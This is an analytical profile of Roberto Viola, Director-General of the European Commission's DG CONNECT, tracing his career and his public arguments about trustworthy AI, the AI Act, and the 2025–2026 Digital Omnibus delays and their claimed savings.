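# Roberto Viola, Director-General of DG CONNECT: career and views on AI

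## From telecoms regulator to head of the Commission's digital department

Roberto Viola is an Italian engineer and civil servant. Since 1 September 2015 he has been Director-General of DG CONNECT, the European Commission department responsible for digital policy. Its full name is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and official documents often shorten it to DG CNECT. A Director-General is the most senior civil servant in a Commission department and answers to a political Commissioner. The Commission is the executive of the European Union. It proposes EU laws, manages most of the EU budget and enforces some of the rules directly.

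The post matters for AI because DG CONNECT prepared the AI Act, the EU regulation on AI that the Commission proposed in April 2021 and that entered into force in August 2024. The department also contains the AI Office, which supervises the companies behind the most capable AI models. The office's strongest powers are new. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that Brussels would be able to demand access to these models from 2 August 2026. By mid-October the rules faced a first test, over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Viola has led the department from the drafting of the law to its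 first enforcement.

### Satellites, then Italian regulation

Viola trained as an electronic engineer at Sapienza University of Rome, where he graduated with honours in 1983 and won a Marconi prize for his thesis in telecommunications. The dates here follow *CV Roberto Viola*, the fullest account of his later career, which gives the month for most posts. The European Commission's shorter official biography, *Roberto Viola* (2025), differs by a year or so. It lists him at the European Space Agency from 1985 and as head of the Italian regulator's staff from 2005.

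After two years as a systems analyst at a company in Rome, Viola joined the European Space Agency's research and technology centre at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in 1986. Until 1993 he was a senior engineer and managed research projects on transmission systems, data networks and the compression of video and audio. He then headed the section for telecommunications and broadcasting satellites and ran a research programme on multimedia applications. He holds patents in the field, and the agency gave him its inventor's medal in 1999. Between 1993 and 1996 he took a master's degree in business administration at the Open University's business school in Britain.

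In July 1999 he moved to AGCOM, the telecommunications and media regulator that the Italian parliament had created two years earlier, as the country opened its telephone market to competition. AGCOM sets the terms on which rival operators may use the network of the former monopoly, Telecom Italia. It also plans broadcasting frequencies and enforces the rules on media ownership and political parties' airtime, and it later began regulating postal services. It is independent of the government, and a board led by a president makes its formal decisions.

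Viola held three posts there. As technical director until May 2001, he oversaw research and technical support on fixed and mobile networks, broadcasting and standards. As director of the regulatory department until July 2004, he was responsible for policy on electronic communications, radio spectrum, broadcasting and media services. He then served as Secretary General until August 2012. *CV Roberto Viola* describes this last job as that of a chief executive, with "policy, operational and strategic responsibility". In practice, the Secretary General manages the staff who prepare the files on which the board votes.

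In December 2008, for example, AGCOM accepted undertakings from Telecom Italia to give competitors access to its network on the same terms as its own retail business. In 2011 AGCOM wrote the rules for the auction of fourth-generation mobile frequencies, which brought the Italian state nearly €4 billion. Neither decision can be attributed simply to Viola, because the board held the votes. The same caution applies to nearly all his work in Brussels.

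### The European bodies, and the move to Brussels

EU telecoms law leaves most day-to-day decisions to national regulators, who may each apply the same rules differently. In 2002 the Commission set up the European Regulatory Group, in which the national regulators advised it and agreed on common approaches. Viola chaired the group in 2007. In November of that year the Commission proposed replacing it with a European telecoms authority that would have had much more influence over national regulators. Governments and the European Parliament scaled back the plan, and the result in 2009 was BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, in which the national regulators kept the votes. AGCOM nominated Viola to BEREC's Board of Regulators. He was still a member in February 2012, the date of BEREC's *2012 Annual Declaration of Commitment of Mr Roberto Viola (AGCOM)* (2012),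 a statement that EU law required from board members each year.

He was also active in the Radio Spectrum Policy Group, where officials from the member states advise the Commission on the use of radio frequencies. The European Commission biography lists him as its chairman in 2010, deputy chairman in 2011 and chairman again from 2012 to 2013. By those dates, he was still chairing the group after he joined the Commission in September 2012.

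He joined DG CONNECT as Deputy Director-General two months after the department had taken its present name and replaced the older Directorate-General for Information Society and Media. A speaker's profile from that period on the lecture site VideoLectures, *Roberto Viola*, lists four directorates under him: electronic communications, international and institutional cooperation, coordination, and media and data. None of them had AI in its title. National regulators such as AGCOM must send many of their draft market decisions to the Commission for review. Viola knew this procedure from the regulator's side, and he now oversaw the officials who reviewed the drafts.

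The promotion came in a reshuffle that the Commission announced on 24 June 2015. According to the European Commission's *Continuity and change* (2015), each Commissioner proposed three senior managers for Director-General, President Jean-Claude Juncker consulted the relevant Vice-Presidents, and the Commission made the decision. Eleven Directors-General changed jobs, and eight deputies, including Viola, became Directors-General. His predecessor, Robert Madelin, became an adviser on innovation in the Commission's in-house think tank.

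In *Roberto Viola Begins New Assignment As Director-General* (2015), a statement from CCIA, a trade association of computer and internet companies, its European vice-president James Waterworth praised Viola's "necessary understanding of technology and political experience". Lobby groups have good reason to be polite to an incoming regulator, so the praise is weak evidence of his ability. The statement is more useful as a record of what the industry expected him to work on. Waterworth named platforms, telecoms and audiovisual services, and did not mention AI.

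### What a Director-General can and cannot do

The College of 27 Commissioners, one from each member state, collectively makes the Commission's political decisions. A Director-General has no vote in the College, but he has influence before it decides and when its decisions are carried out.

The department's officials draft a new law and assess its likely effects. Other departments comment, the responsible Commissioner and their political staff ask for changes, and the College adopts the text as a formal proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend it and have to agree on a final version. The AI Act went through this process, and the final law differed a good deal from DG CONNECT's draft. The 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Parliament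 and the Council added those rules during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared.

A Director-General has more discretion over spending, within the budget and programme purposes that Parliament and the Council set. The Director-General signs for the department's spending and answers for its legality in a yearly report. In enforcement, officials investigate, but the Commission decides whether to fine a large company. So when Viola speaks in public about AI, he may be explaining a decision or preparing the ground for one, but his words do not commit the Commission, and he cannot promise or drop a law.

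As deputy, Viola worked under Neelie Kroes and then, from November 2014, under Günther Oettinger, who was still Commissioner for the digital economy when Viola took over the department. Andrus Ansip, the Vice-President for the digital single market, stood in after Oettinger changed portfolio at the start of 2017. Mariya Gabriel held the job from July 2017 to late 2019, and Thierry Breton from December 2019 until he resigned in September 2024. Breton shared digital policy with Margrethe Vestager, an Executive Vice-President, who covered his portfolio in the last weeks of that Commission. The AI Act dates from their time in office. Since December 2024 Viola has answered to Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. She reports to the other institutions on how the digital rules are working, as in the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President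 Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*.

Viola has outlasted several of his political superiors, and by early December 2026 he appeared to be still in post. On 1 October 2026 Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc*, an Italian news agency report, quoted him as Director-General at a telecoms event, where he argued for fibre networks and for the Digital Networks Act, a telecoms reform that the Commission had proposed that January. A month later a list of senior officials about to leave the Commission was circulating in Brussels. Kommersant's *Politico узнал о готовящихся отставках руководителей ключевых департаментов ЕК* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of Politico's story, names six officials but not Viola. The six may not be the whole list, and the Commission had not confirmed any of the departures. The same report says that the Commission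 has had only one large reshuffle of its top managers since Ursula von der Leyen became President in 2019, which may help to explain Viola's long tenure.

### DG CONNECT and the AI Office

DG CONNECT had 852 staff in 2025. The European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* says the department's tasks are to "support, fund and regulate" digital technology and to enforce the EU's rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI. This unusual mixture means that the same department promotes and polices the European AI industry. Asked about the breadth of the job in the International Institute of Communications' *Q&A with Roberto Viola* (2019), Viola called it "vast and incredibly rewarding" and listed connectivity and trust first among his priorities. Like other Commission managers, he has to publish minutes of his meetings with lobbyists, which gives outsiders some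 idea of who lobbies him.

The AI Office is one of the department's ten directorates. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, works under Viola, and the office is not an independent agency. The Commission created it in early 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. The other directorates cover telecoms networks, data, cybersecurity and media, among other areas. One handles chips, supercomputers and the AI factories, which are EU-backed computing centres for developing AI.

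The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, develops methods for testing them and helps national authorities apply the rest of the AI Act. Three outside groups contribute to its work: an AI Board of member states, a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum of companies and civil society. Uuk reports that at the Forum's meeting on 16 November 2026, the office described its enforcement and recent developments in AI, including incidents and the automation of AI research.

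Whether the office has enough staff is in dispute. Stan put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36 shortly before the new powers took effect, and by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The figure covers only one unit, so it understates the number of people working on the Act, but evaluating frontier models is specialised work that general policy staff can't easily take on. In AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU responds that the law is strong enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or even bans. That response concerns legal powers and doesn't address the complaint about staffing.

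### The AI Act in outline

The Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause serious harm. High-risk systems include AI for uses listed in the law, such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices or machinery. Before selling these systems, providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies. A third group of systems has only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Most other AI, such as spam filters, has no new obligations. General-purpose AI models have their own chapter. Every provider must document the model, adopt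 a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce serious dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

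The original timetable introduced these duties in stages. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for the listed high-risk uses, were due on 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products a year later. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, which Euronews covered in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). But the AI omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk dates. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes this as the first major revision to the Act's implementation.

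## His case for trustworthy AI and the AI Act

In 2017 the European Parliament, not Viola, was asking for a law on AI. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had drafted a report on "civil law rules on robotics" that proposed a legal framework for automation, according to Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016). In the final version, Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a European robotics agency and, in the long run, the legal status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous machines. Viola presented the Commission's first reaction at a seminar in the Parliament. In his introduction to the speech, in the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), he called the report timely and said it raised important questions.

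Viola was more specific that December in a magazine article, *Robotics will be a key driver of economic growth* (2017). He thought it "probably too far-fetched and speculative" to assume that Hollywood-style human-like AI needed rules, since real systems were still very far from behaving like people. He wanted a debate based on what AI could do, which meant gathering data through tests. Meanwhile, the Commission was checking whether its laws on defective products and machinery still worked for robots. Viola also opposed a tax on robots "for the time being", because it could reduce investment in machines that mostly raise productivity and make work safer.

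### Human control, but no law yet

In February 2018, two months before the Commission published its first AI strategy, Viola said that human intervention would be central to it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2018). That December, he wrote in a blog post, *The European Communication on AI has laid out an ambitious plan* (2018), that "AI must enhance human capacity, not replace humans". The AI Act later made this idea a legal duty by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

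On 16 May 2018, though, he told the Parliament's industry committee that his department planned no AI law before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019 (Petitjean, *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*). He did explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a local regulator temporarily lifts some legal obligations so that companies can try something new. Angelika Niebler, a German conservative, pointed out that he had taken no position on legislation.

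That October, Zicari (2018) asked him in the interview *On the Future of AI in Europe* whether AI development needed regulating. Viola left open the possibility of a new law, replying that the EU already had strong rules on product safety, liability, network security and personal data, and would review them "if necessary". Earlier in the interview he had accepted that self-regulation "can be a first stage", adding that public authorities must make sure the legal framework suits the technology.

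The push for AI legislation came from Viola's political superiors. Ursula von der Leyen promised it in July 2019, as the nominee for Commission President, and her Commission outlined it in a White Paper in February 2020, calling the planned rules an "ecosystem of trust". The Commission suggested requiring transparency, traceability and human oversight for high-risk uses in areas such as health, policing and transport, according to eucrim's *Commission*. Viola's public position moved with the Commission's, so his caution in 2018 is poor evidence of what he himself wanted.

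### From safeguards to competitiveness

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Nine days later, Sioli and Viola (*European Commission*, 2021) defended it on the Italian site Agenda Digitale. Sioli was then DG CONNECT's director for AI. They argued that the rules would help the European market by building trust in digital technology, which increases demand, and by giving start-ups that follow them an advantage over competitors abroad.

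Viola has used two examples to explain the first step, from safeguards to trust. In Lugano in December 2023, days after negotiators had agreed on the Act, he accepted a prize from the Möbius foundation and summed up the law's purpose as getting people to accept AI. He said that people feared for their health when the first fast trains appeared, and that rules from a respected authority can help people overcome such fears. His other example was the web, which he thought deserved more suspicion than it got. It was supposed to be a universal library, but clever young Californians saw that they could make money from it, and social media algorithms came to favour false news over good information. *Intelligenza artificiale all’europea* (2023), laRegione's report of the talk, mixes his remarks with the reporter's commentary, so only the outline can safely be attributed to him.

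The two stories suggest different remedies. People whose fear is groundless need reassurance, whereas the web needed limits on what companies could do. Viola's argument works only if the rules change how companies build AI and the public notices the difference.

He put the second step most briefly at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, with the words "no adoption without trust in the technology". He was reading a statement on behalf of the European Union and its member states, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), but he had made the same point under his own name in 2021.

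He stresses adoption because he sees it as Europe's weak point. He told Zicari that the biggest challenge was to get organisations of every size and sector to use AI, not just technology companies. Only 10% of small and medium-sized firms in the EU had used big data analytics the year before. He thought Europe's strong industrial base could put it at the front in applying AI. He also thinks rules can improve competitiveness more directly, through reputation. At a festival in Trento in May 2024, he presented AI "made in Europe" as safe and certified, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *The Future of the AI in Europe with the AI Act* (2024). In CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, Sioli described innovation policy and trust policy as "two sides of the same coin".

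### The biased loan decision

As an example of what safeguards should catch, Viola told Zicari that algorithms review loan applications and help to recruit staff, and that their recommendations may discriminate against certain groups if the data are skewed. Suppose a bank trains a system on twenty years of its own lending decisions, and its staff used to turn down applicants from some districts more often than their finances justified. The system learns to treat the postcode as a sign of risk. It repeats the old pattern faster, without anyone intending it, and rejected applicants can't see why they were turned down.

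The AI Act lists both uses as high-risk and requires providers to check their data for this kind of bias and reduce it. The bank must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation. The Act sets no numerical standard of fairness, so a court would still need ordinary discrimination law to decide whether a particular refusal was illegal. The AI omnibus delayed the main duties until December 2027, nine years after Viola used the example.

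### Does trust bring adoption?

European firms have taken up AI quickly, but the figures do little to confirm Viola's explanation. The trade association DigitalEurope put the share of European companies using AI at 13%, according to IAPP's *European tech industry poses diagnosis, discusses remedies*. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found a similar share in 2024. Its figure for firms with at least ten employees rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Adoption therefore more than doubled before the Act's high-risk rules had taken effect. The more obvious cause is the arrival of cheap and capable generative AI. Some firms may have been reassured that rules were coming, but the figures don't show this.

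Differences between countries are just as hard to attribute to the law. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian firms under the same regulation. People in the Nordic countries have unusually high trust in institutions, which would fit Viola's theory, but Nordic firms were also more digitised to begin with. Firms that had considered AI but not adopted it most often told Eurostat that the reason was a lack of expertise.

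Surveys of individuals offer him more support. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Many people therefore use AI without trusting it, so "no adoption without trust" is false if taken literally. But trust and use were both higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, so the two tend to go together, whichever causes the other. To that extent, a weaker version of the claim seems plausible: distrust should matter most where the stakes are high, as in medicine or credit, and where customers have a choice. The AI Act doesn't yet provide a test of this, because its rules for those uses are still to come.

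### The objection from rights groups

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, disputed the goal itself. In its *submission to the Consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), it told the Commission not to promote the indiscriminate uptake of AI. It asked for mandatory human rights impact assessments, public registers of AI systems and a ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. These demands point to a difficulty for Viola's argument. Greater trust in a system that violates people's rights makes matters worse, so raising trust is a good aim only once the rules have removed the systems that don't deserve it.

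In 2021, Sioli and Viola rejected the claim that the Commission's proposal did not prohibit mass surveillance. They said many national constitutions and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already forbade it. The proposal banned live facial recognition by police in public places, except for major crimes, and treated every permitted use as high-risk. It also let national lawmakers set stricter rules. They described the result as a balance between people who wanted more AI for security and civil rights groups that wanted a complete ban.

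This reply is only partly convincing. The GDPR does not cover police investigations, which come under a separate directive that allows biometric identification where strictly necessary. The proposed ban also covered only live identification, so police could still run facial recognition on recorded footage. Parliament voted for a much broader ban in 2023, but governments insisted on exceptions, which are in the final Act. After the Lugano talk, LaRegione's reporter was similarly worried about exemptions for national security and serious crime, because some EU members are imperfect democracies.

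### General-purpose models and severe risks

Sioli and Viola also claimed that the law would not easily become outdated. They compared it to a slow-release medicine, with general principles in the text and detailed standards to follow. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. By July 2023 the draft already needed revision because the Commission had not anticipated ChatGPT, according to Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023). A list of risky uses works badly for a model that can both write poems and screen job applicants, because its developer doesn't know how customers will use it. Parliament and the Council therefore added a separate chapter for such models.

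In Lugano, Viola discussed that chapter mainly in terms of transparency. Developers often keep the training of their models secret. LaRegione compared the compromise to food labelling, where a company keeps its recipe but has to list the ingredients so that others can check for anything harmful. Viola also had a commercial reason for wanting transparency. He foresaw an "economy of prompts", in which people would earn money by writing instructions for AI models, as developers had by making smartphone apps, and he thought they would do better if they knew what had gone into the models. Prompt writing has not become a market on that scale. By October 2025 he was talking instead about a future web made by AI agents, according to Eunews' *Media and AI, Viola (DG Connect)* (2025).

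Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that turns the chapter's duties into concrete steps, and the Commission received it in July 2025. It has parts on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories agree to monitor and reduce systemic risks and to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk levels, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission promised that, in the first year, it would not accuse signatories of breaking the code if they failed to carry out every commitment immediately. Virkkunen was the code's public advocate and urged companies to sign.

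The politicians who negotiated the Act protested in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that an earlier draft had made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. The final code does require companies to consider such risks, but they must analyse only four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

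Viola has said little about the most severe of these dangers. In his early articles and interviews, he came closest with his 2017 remark about Hollywood AI, and in later ones he talked mostly about bias, privacy, disinformation and investment. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) goes further, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons and unintended problems in controlling autonomous models among its examples of systemic risk. At the UN in 2026, Viola did say that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". He then spoke about harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy use, financial risk and the livelihoods of artists and journalists, but not about loss of control or biological weapons. He was speaking for 27 governments as well as the Commission, so he was not solely responsible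 for the omission.

Experts disagree about how serious such an omission is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others consider catastrophes of that kind implausible, according to the International AI Safety Report, quoted in The Irish Times (2026). The campaigner Maxime Fournes argued in February 2026 that the Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence, as quoted in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. His criticism fits the 2021 draft better than the final law, which requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them.

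Viola has spoken more readily about working with other governments' AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. On 11 July 2024, he and Laurie Locascio, a US under secretary of commerce, opened a technical dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). Its three main topics were watermarks for AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, chiefly weather modelling. These were easier subjects to start with than biological weapons. In an interview with Armangau that September, published as *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*, Viola said that the EU wanted to form "a coalition of like-minded countries" that would also include the safety offices of Britain, Japan, Korea and Canada. In June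 2025, the US government re-established its institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name, according to NIST.

### The burden on companies

With the Act in force, Viola stopped arguing for new rules. "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed," he told Armangau, and he named enforcement of the existing rules as the priority. At a later DigitalEurope conference, he promised no new regulation from DG CONNECT for five years. IAPP reported that the audience responded with gasps and doubtful smiles. Their doubts were justified, as the Digital Networks Act followed, and by July 2026 Viola was telling the UN about the recent Cloud and AI Development Act. He may have meant that there would be no new restrictions on AI companies, but his promise was much broader.

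Companies were more concerned about the rules they already had. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, suggested that the Commission consider pausing the Act, and businesses wanted a two-year "clock-stop". Yvo Volman, a Commission director, ruled out a general moratorium, according to Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Viola took the same position in October, saying that Europe must "move forward on the implementation", Eunews reported. Some critics of the Act are not hostile to regulation. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in GZERO Media's *Europe’s AI Act* (2025) that "we wanted to be first with a flashy AI law". Vittorio Colao, a former Italian digital minister, supports the EU's rules for online platforms but finds the AI Act too complex, according to Constantin's *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*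 (2026).

Sioli and Viola had already tried to answer this objection in 2021, when they wrote that the Act would regulate less than 10% of existing AI applications and impose only five requirements on those. They argued that the list of high-risk uses would limit developers' uncertainty and that start-ups could use sandboxes. The 10% figure is doubtful. When the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 corporate AI systems in 2023, it judged 18% to be high-risk and could not decide about another 40%. The sample was not representative, but the undecided 40% matters more than the exact share, because a company that can't tell whether the rules apply to it has to pay for legal advice either way.

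Sioli and Viola wrote that it had taken several months to work out how the AI Act should fit with existing safety rules. For products such as medical devices, where EU law sets broad principles and leaves the detail to technical standards, the Act would apply directly if AI was essential to the product's safety. For cars and aircraft, which already have very detailed rules, nothing would change until the Commission revised those rules. The distinction is logical, but it means a device maker must satisfy two overlapping laws. The total cost is unknown. DigitalEurope, which lobbies for less regulation, estimates €200 billion a year, but that figure covers the regulatory burden in general.

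By May 2026 Viola had moved closer to the critics. He told Puggioni (2026), in *How the EU's digital omnibus could boost SME investment*, that companies worried less about the cost of following rules than about "unclear interpretations by different authorities". This was a concession, because he had claimed legal certainty as one of the Act's benefits in 2021. He can still keep his original argument, though, since rules can be made clearer without necessarily reducing their number. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* supports that position. It argues that simplification should mean more precise regulation, which would strengthen both trust and competitiveness.

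## His defence of simplifying and delaying the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A month earlier, Viola had said that Europe must move forward with implementing the Act. The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals to amend many EU digital laws. The AI omnibus, which changes the AI Act, became law in July 2026. The data omnibus, which would change the rules on personal data, data sharing and cybersecurity reporting, is still being negotiated.

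### The AI omnibus and the data omnibus

The Commission did not originally propose fixed new dates. It wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were available. If that took too long, the rules would start anyway, at most 16 months late for the uses listed in the Act and 12 months late for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Digital Package*. Parliament and the Council turned these latest possible dates into fixed ones, which appear in CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*:

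| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as machinery and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI omnibus also gives some of the easier terms that small firms already had to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than about 750 employees. The law that Parliament approved in June also bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Most of the Act kept to its timetable. The general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to FPF (2026), a think tank on data protection. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the new law as a broad pause.

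The data omnibus is broader. The Commission wants to merge five data laws into two, reduce the number of cookie banners and let companies report a cyber incident once instead of separately to several authorities. It also wants to amend the GDPR to give companies more legal certainty when they use personal data for AI. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In Parliament, a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, had halted the talks by early December, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv.

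### Deadlines before guidance

Viola defended the package in two interviews in the first half of 2026. The Commission had already adopted both proposals, so he was explaining an official position. In February he told Euractiv that the original deadlines were unfair to European companies because the guidance was not ready. He also complained that start-ups need lawyers before they can begin.

The two complaints are connected. Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires it to check its data for bias but does not list the tests to run. European standards bodies are working out those details. If a company follows one of their harmonised standards, the law presumes that it complies. Without a standard, the start-up must design its own method and pay a lawyer to judge whether a regulator would accept it.

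There is good evidence that the support was late. EAIF (2025), which speaks for European AI start-up associations, warned in October 2025 that even standards published in early 2026 would leave companies only a couple of months to prepare. The law firm CMS adds that national authorities were slow to appear. In *Digital Omnibus*, the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, recommended tying the deadlines to the standards. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis published with the proposals, puts the extra cost of complying without standards at about 34%. This figure is rough because it comes from a survey with 44 responses.

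Viola's word "unfair" is harder to defend. As Cooley points out, the Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, so American companies faced the same dates. European start-ups may have suffered more because they have smaller legal budgets, but that disadvantage comes from their size rather than their nationality. The Commission was also partly responsible for the lack of guidance. The Act required it to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and it missed that deadline. Viola's own department was responsible for that work. In July 2026, FPF still listed guidelines on risk management and quality management as forthcoming.

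The delay also disadvantages the people the rules are meant to protect. Officials accepted in the European Commission document that it could postpone benefits for fundamental rights. They called this proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been impossible or extremely expensive. Consumer groups had told them that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that prepared for August 2026 has now spent money earlier than its competitors without any benefit.

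Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, makes a different complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time. She is largely right about this, since the main duties for high-risk systems are the same as before. But her criticism weakens Viola's case less than it seems to, because if the problem was missing guidance, as he says, companies needed more time.

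In the printed version of his second interview, with Puggioni in May, Viola says that the AI omnibus would cut costs and "[shorten] the application timeline". The editors supplied the bracketed verb, and it is misleading, because the Commission had proposed to delay the high-risk rules. They may have chosen it because he had just been talking about anything that can "shorten time to market". The quotation is therefore not good evidence that Viola expected the rules to apply sooner.

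Viola's better example of a faster route to market was the omnibus's extension of real-world testing to AI inside regulated products, which he called "crucial". A machine maker could then try out a system under real conditions, with safeguards, before completing all the steps needed to sell it.

### Uncertainty matters more than cost

The Commission's own surveys are consistent with Viola's claim that companies worry more about unclear interpretation than about cost. When asked about difficulties with the AI Act, 30% of small and medium-sized firms named uncertainty about its scope, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and only 12% named a lack of resources. In the 44-response survey, 75% of companies complained of ambiguous requirements and missing guidance.

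But the surveys give less support to Viola's specific claim that "different authorities" were to blame. Only 13% of the smaller firms were unsure which authority was responsible for them. Most of the uncertainty was about the law itself. Larger companies did worry that national authorities would apply the Act differently, and the Commission's answer was to give the AI Office more of the supervision.

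According to the European Commission document, larger companies in the surveys tended to ask for changes to the law, whereas smaller ones asked for guidelines, toolkits and subsidised assessments. Guidelines and toolkits don't require an omnibus. Viola himself told Puggioni that "simplification alone is not enough" and that companies also need investment and financial support.

### Where the €5 billion comes from

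Viola said in an interview in May that companies could save €5 billion by 2029. In the printed interview, he attributes the whole amount to the single system for reporting cyber incidents. The figure covers both halves of the Digital Omnibus, and the reporting system accounts for about 2% of it. The interview was edited for length, so a cut may have caused the error. In the introduction, Puggioni correctly attributes the saving to simpler rules in general.

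The original is a table at the end of the European Commission document, which gives a total of up to €5.05 billion for businesses. Officials added one-off savings of about €1.04 billion to three years of annual savings, at up to €1.34 billion a year. Multiplying out the annual figures gives these shares:

| Measure | Proposal | Maximum saving by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners | Data omnibus | €2.46 billion |
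| Changes to the AI Act | AI omnibus | €1.29 billion |
| Lighter rules for custom-made cloud services | Data omnibus | €1.02 billion |
| Other changes to data-sharing rules | Data omnibus | €0.16 billion |
| Single reporting point for cyber incidents | Data omnibus | €0.12 billion |

Nearly half of the savings therefore come from cookie banners, and only a quarter from the AI Act. That quarter depends on bold assumptions. More than half of it comes from relaxing a duty to train staff in using AI. Officials assumed that this duty cost 222,750 companies an average of €1,000 each, although they had no direct measurement of it. Most of the rest comes from the delay. Officials counted that saving in full for 2027, 2028 and 2029, but the extra cost of working without standards would disappear as soon as the standards arrived.

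The timetable has slipped as well. The estimate assumes that all the measures apply from early 2027, and three-quarters of the savings depend on the data omnibus, which Parliament has not yet voted on. Each year of delay removes about €0.9 billion from the total for 2029. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments also want national reporting portals instead of the single European one Viola praised.

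The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, makes the more basic criticism that the Commission did not carry out a comprehensive impact assessment and that its savings estimates are "overly simplistic and one-sided". The staff document supports this criticism. Officials put a price on a saved hour of paperwork but not on a biased hiring decision that the delayed rules might have prevented, although they did discuss the effects on rights in words. The €5 billion estimate covers only what companies save, so it doesn't show whether Europe as a whole gains.

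### Privacy and the court rulings

Viola told Euractiv that the changes to data protection follow existing court rulings and regulators' guidance. The two main changes concern AI training and the definition of personal data, and his claim is much stronger for the first.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about a person who can be identified. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the coded records to a research company, the records are still personal data for the hospital. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about coded comments passed to the consultancy Deloitte, that such data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. The Commission wanted to write this into the GDPR's definition of personal data, and said in its explanation that it was codifying the judgment.

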